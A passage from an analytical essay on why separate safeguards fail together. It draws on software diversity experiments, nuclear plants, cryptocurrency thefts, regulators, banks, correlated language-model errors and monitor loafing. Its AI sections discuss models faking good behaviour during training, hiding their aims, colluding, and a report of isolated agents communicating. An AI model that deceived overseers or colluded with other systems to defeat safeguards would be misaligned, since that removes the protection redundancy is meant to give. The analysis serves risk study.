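Cai and colleagues also estimate that three programs were about 15,000 times as reliable as one. This is too high because they count each joint failure against a single trio, when any given pair of programs belongs to 32. Counting all 32 lowers the gain to about 460, which is still far above the nineteen and thirty of the earlier experiments. Cai and colleagues attribute the higher gain to the stable specification, better-taught students and a more tightly controlled procedure. The specification is a plausible reason, since it is the one thing that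 every team has to read. Peter Bishop, in a survey cited in van der Meulen's *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), identifies the specification and its interpretation as the major cause of similar faults across such experiments.

### Contest programs and commercial software

Van der Meulen had far more data, from a programming-contest website with over 2.5 million programs written for more than 1,500 problems. A pair of reliable programs was on average about a hundred times less likely than a single one to fail without anyone noticing. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, since careless mistakes can occur almost anywhere.

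Writing the two programs in different languages helped only a little when the choice was between C, C++ and Pascal. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* looked at a wider range of deliberate differences. Some combinations did much better than leaving the programmers to differ by chance, but the gains varied a lot between problems, and the results didn't support a rule such as "the more diversity the better".

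Contest programs are short, so the pattern may not hold for commercial software. Van der Meulen describes two studies of commercial software with differing results. Ilir Gashi went through bug reports for four database products and found very few bugs that affected more than one product, and none that caused failures in more than two. But Les Hatton and Andy Roberts gave the same seismic data to nine commercial packages, written separately from the same or similar published algorithms, and the results disagreed in the first or second decimal place. The disagreements weren't random, so averaging the nine answers would not have reliably removed the errors. Neither study gives a joint failure rate.

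When failures are very rare, experiments can't show whether two systems fail independently. American aviation rules allow a critical system to fail about once in a billion hours. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, both would fail together once in ten billion hours, comfortably within the limit. Checking that directly would take billions of hours of running, and anyone able to do that could test a single program to the same standard instead. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independence at this level. Authorities that guard against a once-in-a-century disaster have the same problem, with much less data.

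### Redundant equipment in nuclear plants

The longest record of redundant safety equipment failing together comes from nuclear plants. Operators report failures of pumps, valves, breakers and emergency generators. In the United States, analysts at Idaho National Laboratory read these reports for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to find cases where one cause affected several copies of a component. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs an exchange of similar reports among its member countries.

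Much of this work requires judgment. If one pump has failed and its twin is badly worn but still runs, analysts have to decide how much of a joint failure to record. They also have to decide how close together two failures must be to count as one event. Since joint failures are rare at any one plant, analysts pool data from many plants, which may differ in how well they are run.

In the 1980s, American analysts including Karl Fleming and Ali Mosleh studied reactor records and estimated an average beta factor of about 10%, ranging from roughly 3% to 20% by component type. Later American estimates are often lower, at a few per cent. Adding a second identical component can reduce failures at most tenfold if the beta factor is 10%, and about 33-fold if it is 3%.

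The recurring causes are faults in design or manufacture, mistakes in maintenance and testing, and harsh surroundings such as heat, dirt or water. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, two breakers, either of which could shut the reactor down, both stuck when the automatic signal came because the plant had neglected to maintain the same part in each. An operator shut the reactor down within about half a minute using a manual control, which worked the same breakers through a different part that hadn't stuck. Both breakers had also stuck three days earlier, but the staff hadn't realised.

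At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami flooded most of the emergency diesel generators. Three had a different, air-cooled design and stood in places that stayed dry. Their design and location protected all three, but only one kept supplying power. The other two were useless because water in a basement had ruined the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors.

### Nine keys at Ronin

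Two cryptocurrency thefts show that requiring several signatures can fail to protect a system when the signatures are separate only in name. Both systems required k of n signatures, and the thieves obtained enough each time.

Ronin, a network built by the game company Sky Mavis, has a "bridge" that holds customers' money while they use it elsewhere. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators, and Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. In November 2021, when traffic was heavy, a fifth validator, the Axie DAO, gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

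In March 2022, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis therefore had all five signatures. They took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency, together worth over $600 million. Sky Mavis found out six days later, after a customer complained that he couldn't withdraw his money. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

If each of the nine validators had a 1% chance of being compromised by an attacker in a given year, and those chances were independent, the chance of losing five or more would have been about 1 in 80 million. Because five signatures were available from one company, the chance under the same rule would have been at least 1 in 100.

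Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold from five signatures to eight. Its own validators were then no longer enough to approve a withdrawal, but any two validators could halt withdrawals by going offline. If each is offline 1% of the time, independently, this happens about 0.3% of the time, which seems an acceptable tradeoff. Revoking the fifth signature in December would have had no drawback and would have stopped this theft, at least until the attackers compromised another validator.

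### One screen at Bybit

The signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, really were different people. In February 2025 several of them, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. The transaction actually gave thieves control of one of the wallets, and they emptied it. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion and again blamed North Korea.

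All the signers had read the description of the transfer in software from the same company, Safe. Investigators traced the fault to Safe, whose systems the attackers had compromised. Each signer therefore made a sensible decision based on false information, as with the false safety report in the running example.

At Bybit, different people already held the keys, but they all relied on the same display, so adding more signers would have made little difference. Having one person check the transaction with software from another source would have helped more. Ronin was a different case, where the remedy was to spread the keys among more organisations.

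### Regulators judging the same drugs

Drug regulators come closest to a natural experiment, because several of them judge the same products on their own authority. The best-known case is thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany, Britain and dozens of other countries from the late 1950s and caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Some of these countries had no regulator that could have refused it. Britain set up a body to judge the safety of new drugs only in 1963, in response to the disaster. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking the manufacturer for more data and never approved the drug. She first withheld approval mainly because she was worried about nerve damage, before she had any evidence of birth defects.

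The American decision protected Americans because a medicine mostly harms people where it is sold. Children elsewhere remained at risk until their own countries withdrew the drug.

Today the regulators rarely disagree. Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared American and European decisions on 107 new drugs and found that the two agencies eventually agreed on 98% of them. We can't infer from this how often they err together. They may agree because both are nearly always right, or because both rely on the same clinical trials, which the manufacturer has usually run. We would need to know which approvals were mistakes to separate these explanations, and mistakes often take years to emerge.

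### Banks that diversify in the same way

In banking, safety measures that work for each institution can make joint failure more likely. *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examines the standard advice that a bank should spread its money over many assets. Doing so makes a bank less likely to fail, but if all banks spread their money in the same way, they come to own the same assets and fail together.

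Suppose two banks can invest in two kinds of asset, whose losses are independent. Each year, each asset has an 8% chance of a moderate loss, which ruins a bank that holds only that asset, and a 2% chance of a severe loss, which ruins a bank with even half its money in that asset.

| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
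| Exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure by more than half, so each has good reason to do it. But it also makes it more than four times as likely that both fail. If losing both banks does over five times as much damage as losing one, society is better off when each holds a different asset, even though more banks then fail on average. A regulator who inspects the banks one at a time would see only that each had become safer.

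Beale and colleagues conclude that a regulator concerned about the whole system should encourage banks to diversify in different ways. Their result comes from a model, and the right amount of difference depends on how fast the damage grows as more banks fail, which is hard to estimate.

### Basel and the case for common rules

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, makes a similar argument about the regulators. Since 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has agreed on how much capital banks should hold against losses. Its first accord required $8 of capital for every $100 lent to an ordinary company, $4 for every $100 of home mortgages, and nothing for the government debt of most rich countries. A 2004 revision required $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities under its standard method, and as little as about $0.56 for banks allowed to use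 their own internal ratings.

These numbers made some assets much cheaper to hold than others in many countries at once. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), Romano argues that they pushed banks around the world towards the same strategies, so that when regulators misjudged mortgages, banks in many countries suffered together. European banks also held a lot of Greek government debt, which the rules treated as safe. In 2012 its private holders lost more than half of its face value. Romano proposes keeping the accords but letting countries depart from them, subject to review by the others, so that a mistake in the common rules doesn't affect every country.

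The main argument for harmonisation is that bank failures cross borders. The Basel Committee was set up in 1974, after the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, caused losses at banks in other countries. A lax country's bank failures can therefore hurt its neighbours whether or not they share its rules. Countries that compete for banking business may also undercut one another's standards, in which case their separate rules would all err in the same direction. Common definitions of capital help supervisors and investors compare banks across countries and notice when one is unusually weak.

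The evidence that the Basel accords contributed to the crisis is reasonable but inconclusive. Cheap credit and over-generous credit ratings also pushed banks towards mortgages, and no one has measured how much each factor contributed. Canada and Australia followed the accords too, and none of their major banks failed. Canada had also capped its banks' total assets relative to their capital, which the accords didn't then require. This suggests that a common minimum leaves room for useful differences, provided that countries add their own safeguards.

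I think the strongest version of Romano's argument concerns the risk weights.

If a shared minimum for total capital is wrong, it can only be too low, and any country can require more. Shared risk weights also give every bank a reason to prefer the same assets, so an error in the weights pushes all the banks towards the same loss.

### What each kind of separation achieved

The measured gains differ mostly according to what the separate parties still had in common.

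| What was separate | What they still shared | Effect of the separation on joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of 27 programs | Specification, hard cases | A second program cut failures 54-fold |
| Authors of contest programs | Problem, hard cases | A second program cut failures about 100-fold |
| Duplicate reactor components | Design, maintenance, site | A second component cuts failures at most tenfold at a beta factor of 10% |
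| Ronin's nine validators | One company could sign for five | No protection once that company was compromised |
| Bybit's signers | The display | No protection against a false display |

Having different people do the work removes many individual slips, which accounts for most of the gain in the software experiments. It helps much less when the case itself is difficult, and not at all when everyone receives the same false information. Different equipment helped at Salem and Fukushima, but only where it didn't depend on the same damaged part.

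None of the large gains comes from regulators. They make few decisions, the correct answer is often unknown, and different agencies usually read the same evidence, so it would be optimistic to guess that a second agency reduces wrong approvals by a factor of 50 or 100. If two agencies share a tenth of their errors, as the reactor components did on average, the second reduces wrong approvals by at most a factor of ten. The most promising way to do better is to give the second agency its own source of evidence.

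## Do AI systems from different developers make different mistakes?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, share more mistakes across developers than you would expect given their separate origins. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. Researchers disagree about whether this reflects a flaw the models have in common or just difficult questions. Either way, the risk is the same for a rule that requires several models to consent. There is much less evidence on whether models would also behave dangerously together.

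### How separately built models could share errors

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, much of it from the public internet. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Nearly all developers also use the same basic network design, the transformer.

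Shared training data is the best-supported explanation for shared errors. If a false claim is common online, every model that learns from the internet may repeat it. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested the idea on small prediction models and found that models trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people. That test is hard to repeat on the largest language models because their developers rarely publish the training data.

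The other explanations for shared errors are weaker. Models with the same architecture do share more errors, but they are often also derived from the same earlier model, so the architecture may not be the cause. Similar fine-tuning could plausibly give rival models the same tendencies, but this is mostly conjecture. A developer can also train a model to reproduce a rival's answers, which should copy some of the mistakes too, but outsiders can seldom tell how common this is.

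### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It uses models' answers from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measures how often their answers matched on the questions both got wrong.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
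|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Matching wrong answers, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Matches if models chose among the wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that matched more often than that | 97.5% | 100% |

Having the same developer raised the match rate by only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect than developer on HELM. Two models of average accuracy from different companies matched about 60% of the time, while two that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 74% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer.

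This could mean the best models are converging on the same misconceptions, but it could also come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are marked as making the same error, and this would happen most often with accurate models.

On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A committee that included both would in effect have counted one model's judgment twice.

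Kim and colleagues also found that when one model marked the work of less accurate models, it overrated them, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An AI system that audits another developer's system could miss errors for the same reason.

In a third test, they simulated employers who use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every employer had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Not all of the difference is error, because the employers were filling the same job and good judges would also have tended to reject the same unsuitable people.

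### Three models' forecasts

A decision to approve or refuse can be wrong in only one way, so whether models give the same wrong answer matters less than how often they are wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different companies, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, using questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

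The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. Because some models may have seen the outcomes in their training data, Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly and with high confidence. The average barely changed, rising to 0.78. He compares these figures with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier work found between human forecasters.

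The 0.77 correlation is less alarming than it sounds, because both errors in each pair are calculated from the same outcome. If two people independently picked random forecasts between 30% and 70% for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95, even with no shared information or bias. This is because both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Calculating the correlations separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative.

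Still, the correlation does limit how much averaging the forecasts can help. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses a standard formula for the variance of an average, from which it follows that

equivalent number of uncorrelated models = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this is about 1.2. Spiro's own estimate is 1.3, which is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of models.

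Spiro also found that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, human forecasters on the site were most biased on roughly the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both people and models overestimated by about 25 points. This fits the idea that models learn errors from human writing. If so, a human agency isn't fully independent of an AI reviewer either. But five topics are too few to be confident, and the correlation narrowly missed statistical significance.

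### A test of newer models

Developers have since replaced the three models in Spiro's study, and the leaderboard models in Kim and colleagues' study are older still. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models. The multiple-choice part had 305 questions with four options each, and the models had no internet access. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 90.5% correct, and the weakest model got 57.7%.

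The models did worse when they had to write out their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, none scored above 0.45 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct.

Newer models therefore still make many mistakes, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they make the same ones. With these scores, the best and the weakest model could both be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 9.5% of the multiple-choice questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4%.

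Reliability varied across areas of law. If most models are less reliable in the same areas, their errors will coincide more often than independent errors would.

### The dispute over difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that claims of excessive agreement depend on how much agreement the analyst expected. Monoculture here means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models and so tend to err together. Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.

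A common baseline for how often two models should agree accounts for each model's accuracy but not for how hard each question is. Two models can then agree more than the baseline predicts even though neither influences the other, as with the jurisdictions that judged a mix of easy and hard proposals. If each model gets 80% of questions right, the baseline predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 68% of them. But if each gets all of an easy half right and 60% of a hard half, both will be right or both wrong on 76%.

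Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assumes that

probability of a correct response = Φ(a × model's ability + d),

where Φ converts any number into a probability, d measures how easy the item is, and a measures how strongly success on it depends on ability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counts as difficult. Once they had allowed for difficulty in this way, most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative.

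Jo and colleagues also acknowledge that having to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers weakens this result. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the question looks hard, and the analysis attributes the shared error to difficulty rather than correlation. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models, which did well on some of the questions that OpenAI's models did poorly on.

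Jo and colleagues saw the same thing with small models that predict people's incomes. Forty random forests, which are one type of model, looked uncorrelated when analysed by themselves but correlated when the analysis included other types. They also prove that adding enough hidden features of the questions can make any pattern of agreement look like independence. So we can't determine from the leaderboard answers alone what counts as too much agreement.

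Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models in HELM share flaws or only have difficulty with the same questions. They conclude that some monoculture exists on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of contributors. The models there formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to their origins than to their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects.

The dispute over why AI models make the same mistakes matters more for reducing risk than for estimating it. If two AI reviewers both approve a harmful proposal, the harm is the same whether a shared falsehood misled them or the case was hard. Even if their errors are independent among cases of equal difficulty, they coincide more often overall than pⁿ implies, as with separately written programs. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the models learned a falsehood from the same websites, a toxicologist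 who learned from experiments might catch it. If the case would mislead anyone, adding the toxicologist won't help, and the committee needs better evidence or less confidence in its judgment. Comparing the models' errors with those of human experts on the same cases would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Polling several models

Polling several models can improve their answers, but the gain varies a lot with the task. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) summarises two studies that found limits to polling. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling models about what is true can fail to beat a single answer and can strengthen a misconception the models share. Turkmen and colleagues found that the gain from a majority vote levels off when errors are correlated.

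*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) contains a calculation of where the gain stops. Each model's chance of error depends partly on a factor that affects all the models and partly on one of its own. The number ρ measures how large the shared part is. If each model errs 10% of the time, a majority vote among an unlimited number of models errs

- 0.2% of the time when ρ is 0.2,
- 3.5% when ρ is 0.5,
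- 7.6% when ρ is 0.8.

Under the same model, if the five jurisdictions in the running example all relied on AI reviewers with a ρ of 0.5, they would all approve a harmful proposal about 0.6% of the time, roughly 600 times as often as if their errors were independent. Five reviewers would still be much safer than one, which errs 10% of the time.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports more encouraging results. One model produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and agreement among different models was used to choose one. On seven benchmarks, this method scored 0.5 to 20 percentage points higher than choosing the first model's most common answer. The paper attributes the improvement to the models' errors being less correlated.

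The type of question probably explains part of the difference. A calculation can go wrong in thousands of ways, so two models that both make a mistake will usually reach different numbers, and agreement between two models is good evidence that they are right. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the models can only approve or refuse a proposal, because two reviewers who are both wrong about the same proposal will always give the same answer.

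He and Yu argue that a committee of AI reviewers should set its approval threshold by estimating how many of them might endorse the same bad act at once. If a single false document could mislead six of nine reviewers, approval should require at least seven votes. Counting the companies that built the reviewers doesn't provide this estimate.

### Training for different errors

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether developers can train several models on one dataset so that the models rarely all fail on the same case. They prove mathematical results for models that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will or won't repay. They haven't tested the methods on real systems.

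The answer depends on why the models fail. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group that always repays, and several banks train their models on the same 1,000 past loans. There is a 37% chance that those loans include nobody from the group. Every bank's model may then reject the group, however many times the banks retrain it on those loans. With 5,000 loans the chance falls to 0.7%, and getting it below 1 in 100,000 takes about 11,500 loans. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, no training method can make up for the missing information.

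In other cases the data are good enough, but training involves chance. A developer usually starts from random settings, and an unlucky start can lead to a mistake that a different start would avoid. Retraining on the same data does help here. Cohen and colleagues assume that, for a given start, the model's prediction on the case would rarely change if the developer collected a fresh dataset. If the chance of a change is at most r, and a single model errs on the case with probability q, then for most datasets

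probability that all k models err ≤ (2q + √r)ᵏ.

With q at 5% and r at 1%, all five models err together at most 0.03% of the time. However, this guarantee covers only 90% of possible datasets, and the other 10% are likely to be missing something important.

Giving each model its own data is simpler and usually needs less data overall. If five models learned from independent datasets and each had a 5% chance of erring on a case, all five would err on it about once in three million times. Cohen and colleagues show that even when the total data is fixed, two models trained on separate halves can have a better guarantee against joint failure than one model trained on everything and used twice. Each model may be slightly worse, but the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

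Much of this gain could disappear if the systems are built on the same pretrained model, as many commercial products are. A flaw in that model affects all of them, and fine-tuning each on separate data won't necessarily remove it. The calculation is the same as for jurisdictions with an unknown common error rate.

### Wrong answers and dangerous conduct

An AI system could contribute to a disaster by misjudging a case or by pursuing an aim its developers never intended. The test results are relevant to the first danger. If a government used language models to review plans for experiments on dangerous viruses, a wrong approval would be a wrong answer to a hard question, and the studies above give good reason to expect that several models would sometimes wrongly approve the same plan.

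Exam results are much better evidence of what a model knows than of how it would behave with power over something important, because a model can know that an act is harmful and do it anyway. Two models with the same gaps in their legal knowledge might have very different aims, and two models that never give the same wrong answer might both learn to hide their aims from their developers.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2020 essay that the most advanced AI systems will probably be near copies of one another. Training a large model costs far more than running it, so a company will use one model for many jobs instead of training a new one for each. Rivals will tend to imitate whatever worked for the leader. Hubinger therefore expected that either nearly all advanced systems would share their developers' aims or almost none would.

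His first reason is convincing, since many businesses already build their products on the same few models. The second is less certain, because companies keep many of their methods secret and may solve the same problem differently. His argument gives a reason to expect similar conduct but doesn't measure it.

If he is right, dividing any kind of authority among copies would work poorly. Under joint consent, five copies that read the same proposal would mostly reach the same decision, so the other four would add little protection to the first. Under unilateral power, the copies would face different situations, any of which could trigger the same flaw. If one task in 1,000 triggers it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies goes wrong on its next task is 63%.

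### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

Even developers who don't copy each other's models may rely on the same safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and which of seven conditions could make each one fail.

The first condition is that the technique is so expensive or limiting that developers won't use it. The second is that systems become too capable for the technique or improve in sudden jumps. The third is that a system learns early in training to fake good behaviour. The fourth is that AI systems collude with each other. The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. The sixth is that checking a piece of work is no easier than doing it. The last is that good behaviour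 in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers by written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
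| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation; possibly cost |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter patterns inside the model | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals | Cost; possibly capability and collusion |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker models, then trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation |

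The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. They also share five weaknesses, so a developer that uses all three gets less protection than it would from three techniques with no weaknesses in common. Three companies that each use one of them have much the same problem. If deception emerges early in training, for example, it could defeat all three companies' safeguards at once.

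Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. But if just a tenth of each technique's failures came from a common cause, all ten would fail together about once in a hundred times.

They call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on argument rather than experiment. Some of the judgments are debatable. For example, their summary table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they say in the discussion that it may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a weakness might also fail in different cases, just as programs with the same fault sometimes failed on different inputs. So the table shows where joint failures could come from, but not how likely they are.

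Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, poor generalisation, so Dung and Mai think they could work well together. As far as they know, however, nobody has yet built debate into a highly capable general-purpose system. Scientist AI avoids most of the weaknesses of the cheap techniques, but it would probably be less capable than its competitors for some time, so a company in a race has little reason to build it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could do so instead. Adding one Scientist AI to a committee of AI reviewers might give more protection than adding several systems that different companies built with the usual methods.

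Unlike a shared weakness, collusion requires contact between the systems. Preventing that contact may be difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another.

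## Do separate authorities stay independent once they know of one another?

Separate authorities often become less independent once they know of one another. A checker may take less care because a colleague will look at the same work, and a laboratory may skip tests because a rival is close behind. The calculations so far gave each jurisdiction a fixed error rate, but a jurisdiction partly chooses its error rate, and the choice can depend on what it expects the others to do. The effect varies widely with the arrangement, and some pairs of inspectors work as hard as people working alone.

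### More guards and less security

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

One problem is that each new guard might be working for the attackers. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* compares this to adding an engine to an aircraft, which makes it less likely that all the engines stop but more likely that one catches fire and brings down the aircraft. In a database cited in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Matthew Bunn and Sagan, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

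Adding guards can also lead to shirking, where each guard relies on the others to notice an intruder, and to overcompensation, where managers who feel safer take on more dangerous work. If extra guards halve the risk at each site and managers then open twice as many sites, the total risk stays the same.

Sagan illustrated shirking with an example in which a guard is 75% effective alone and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how effectiveness declines. He multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every guard added, instead of subtracting 15 points.

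| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption implies that five guards are worse than one and that six are useless. Bunn finds this implausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. He adds that guards may become more effective in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task, so no insider works alone.

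Bunn concedes that there is no public data on which curve is right. He suggests using the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage with laser weapons to find out, although guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security force that keeps hiring until people feel safe. When insiders infiltrated it, security fell even as the force grew. Shirking alone only wasted effort, but it made the insider problem worse because managers hired more guards to compensate. The shirking result partly follows from an assumption that no guard's effectiveness drops below 55%, which means enough hiring always makes up the loss.

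### A second checker who makes both careless

Suppose one checker misses 10% of dangerous flaws. If a second checker is equally good and their errors are independent, only 1% of the flaws get past both. But if each relies on the other and misses a larger share, q, the share that gets past both is q². The second checker's benefit disappears when q² reaches 10%, which happens when each checker misses about 32% of the flaws, more than three times as many as before. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the benefit disappears when each misses 25%.

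Even conscientious checkers can become less careful when they know that someone else is checking too. Suppose that halving an error rate always takes the same effort, and that a checker working alone stops at 10% because another halving would prevent too little harm to be worth it. If a colleague already catches two thirds of the flaws, each halving prevents only a third as much harm, so the checker stops sooner. If both reason like this, they stop when the chance that both miss a flaw is 10%, for example when each misses 32%. Adding the second checker has then halved the first one's work but left the chance of missing a flaw unchanged.

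Each halving probably takes more effort than the last. If it takes twice as much, the checkers stop when each misses about 22%, and 4.6% gets past both. That is better than 10% but still well above 1%.

The incentive to slacken disappears if each checker is held responsible for every flaw it misses, including those its colleague catches. Each then gains just as much from being careful whatever its colleague does, so each has reason to stay at 10%.

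### Experiments with paired monitors

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, operate a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. The participants ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system that gave 144 reports on reaction chambers. To check a report fully, they had to open two sets of readings. The researchers told some participants that they alone were responsible, and told the others that a partner was checking the same reports and that only the team's performance counted.

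People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, and people with a partner checked 85. At least one member of each pair checked 125. Two people who each checked as many reports as those working alone, and picked them independently, would have covered about 137. Adding a second person therefore reduced the number of unchecked reports from 32 to 19, whereas full effort by both would have reduced it to about 7.

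The difference between 125 and 112 wasn't statistically significant, so Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. With so few participants, the result is also compatible with a modest benefit. But the trend was discouraging, because the pairs' advantage mostly disappeared after about eight minutes.

Dietlind Cymek followed this up with two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who worked with a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each performed about as well as a person working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. This fits the example above, where checkers stay careful if they answer for their own misses.

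Working in a pair doesn't always cause loafing. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), 60 people searched 320 images resembling mammograms for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. A tenth of the images contained an E. In the pairs, one person inspected the images after the other, and neither could see the other's marks.

Inspectors working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two people who each found 40% independently would have found 64% between them. (Cymek gives 65%, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The paired inspectors searched for as long as those working alone and covered as much of each image. They happened to find slightly more targets individually, 50% for the first inspector and 46% for the second. Independent errors at those rates would have given 73%, so the pairs' errors were very close to independent.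 The pairs also raised 3.0 false alarms on average, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

In another of Cymek's experiments, the second inspector could see the first one's marks. Second inspectors searched for less time than first inspectors but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

Working with a machine can have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people inspected circuit boards either alone or after a robot had marked most of the defects but missed five. Of those five, people working with the robot found 3.3 on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups said they had put in a lot of effort. Asking officials whether they still check an AI system's work carefully may therefore reveal very little.

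Loafing was clearest when people had other work to do and expected to be evaluated only jointly. It didn't appear when inspectors checked the same images one after the other without seeing each other's answers. These were short laboratory sessions, though. A regulator could be more careful because it has a reputation to protect, but it also has years to learn that another agency usually catches the problems.

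### Voting as if yours were the deciding vote

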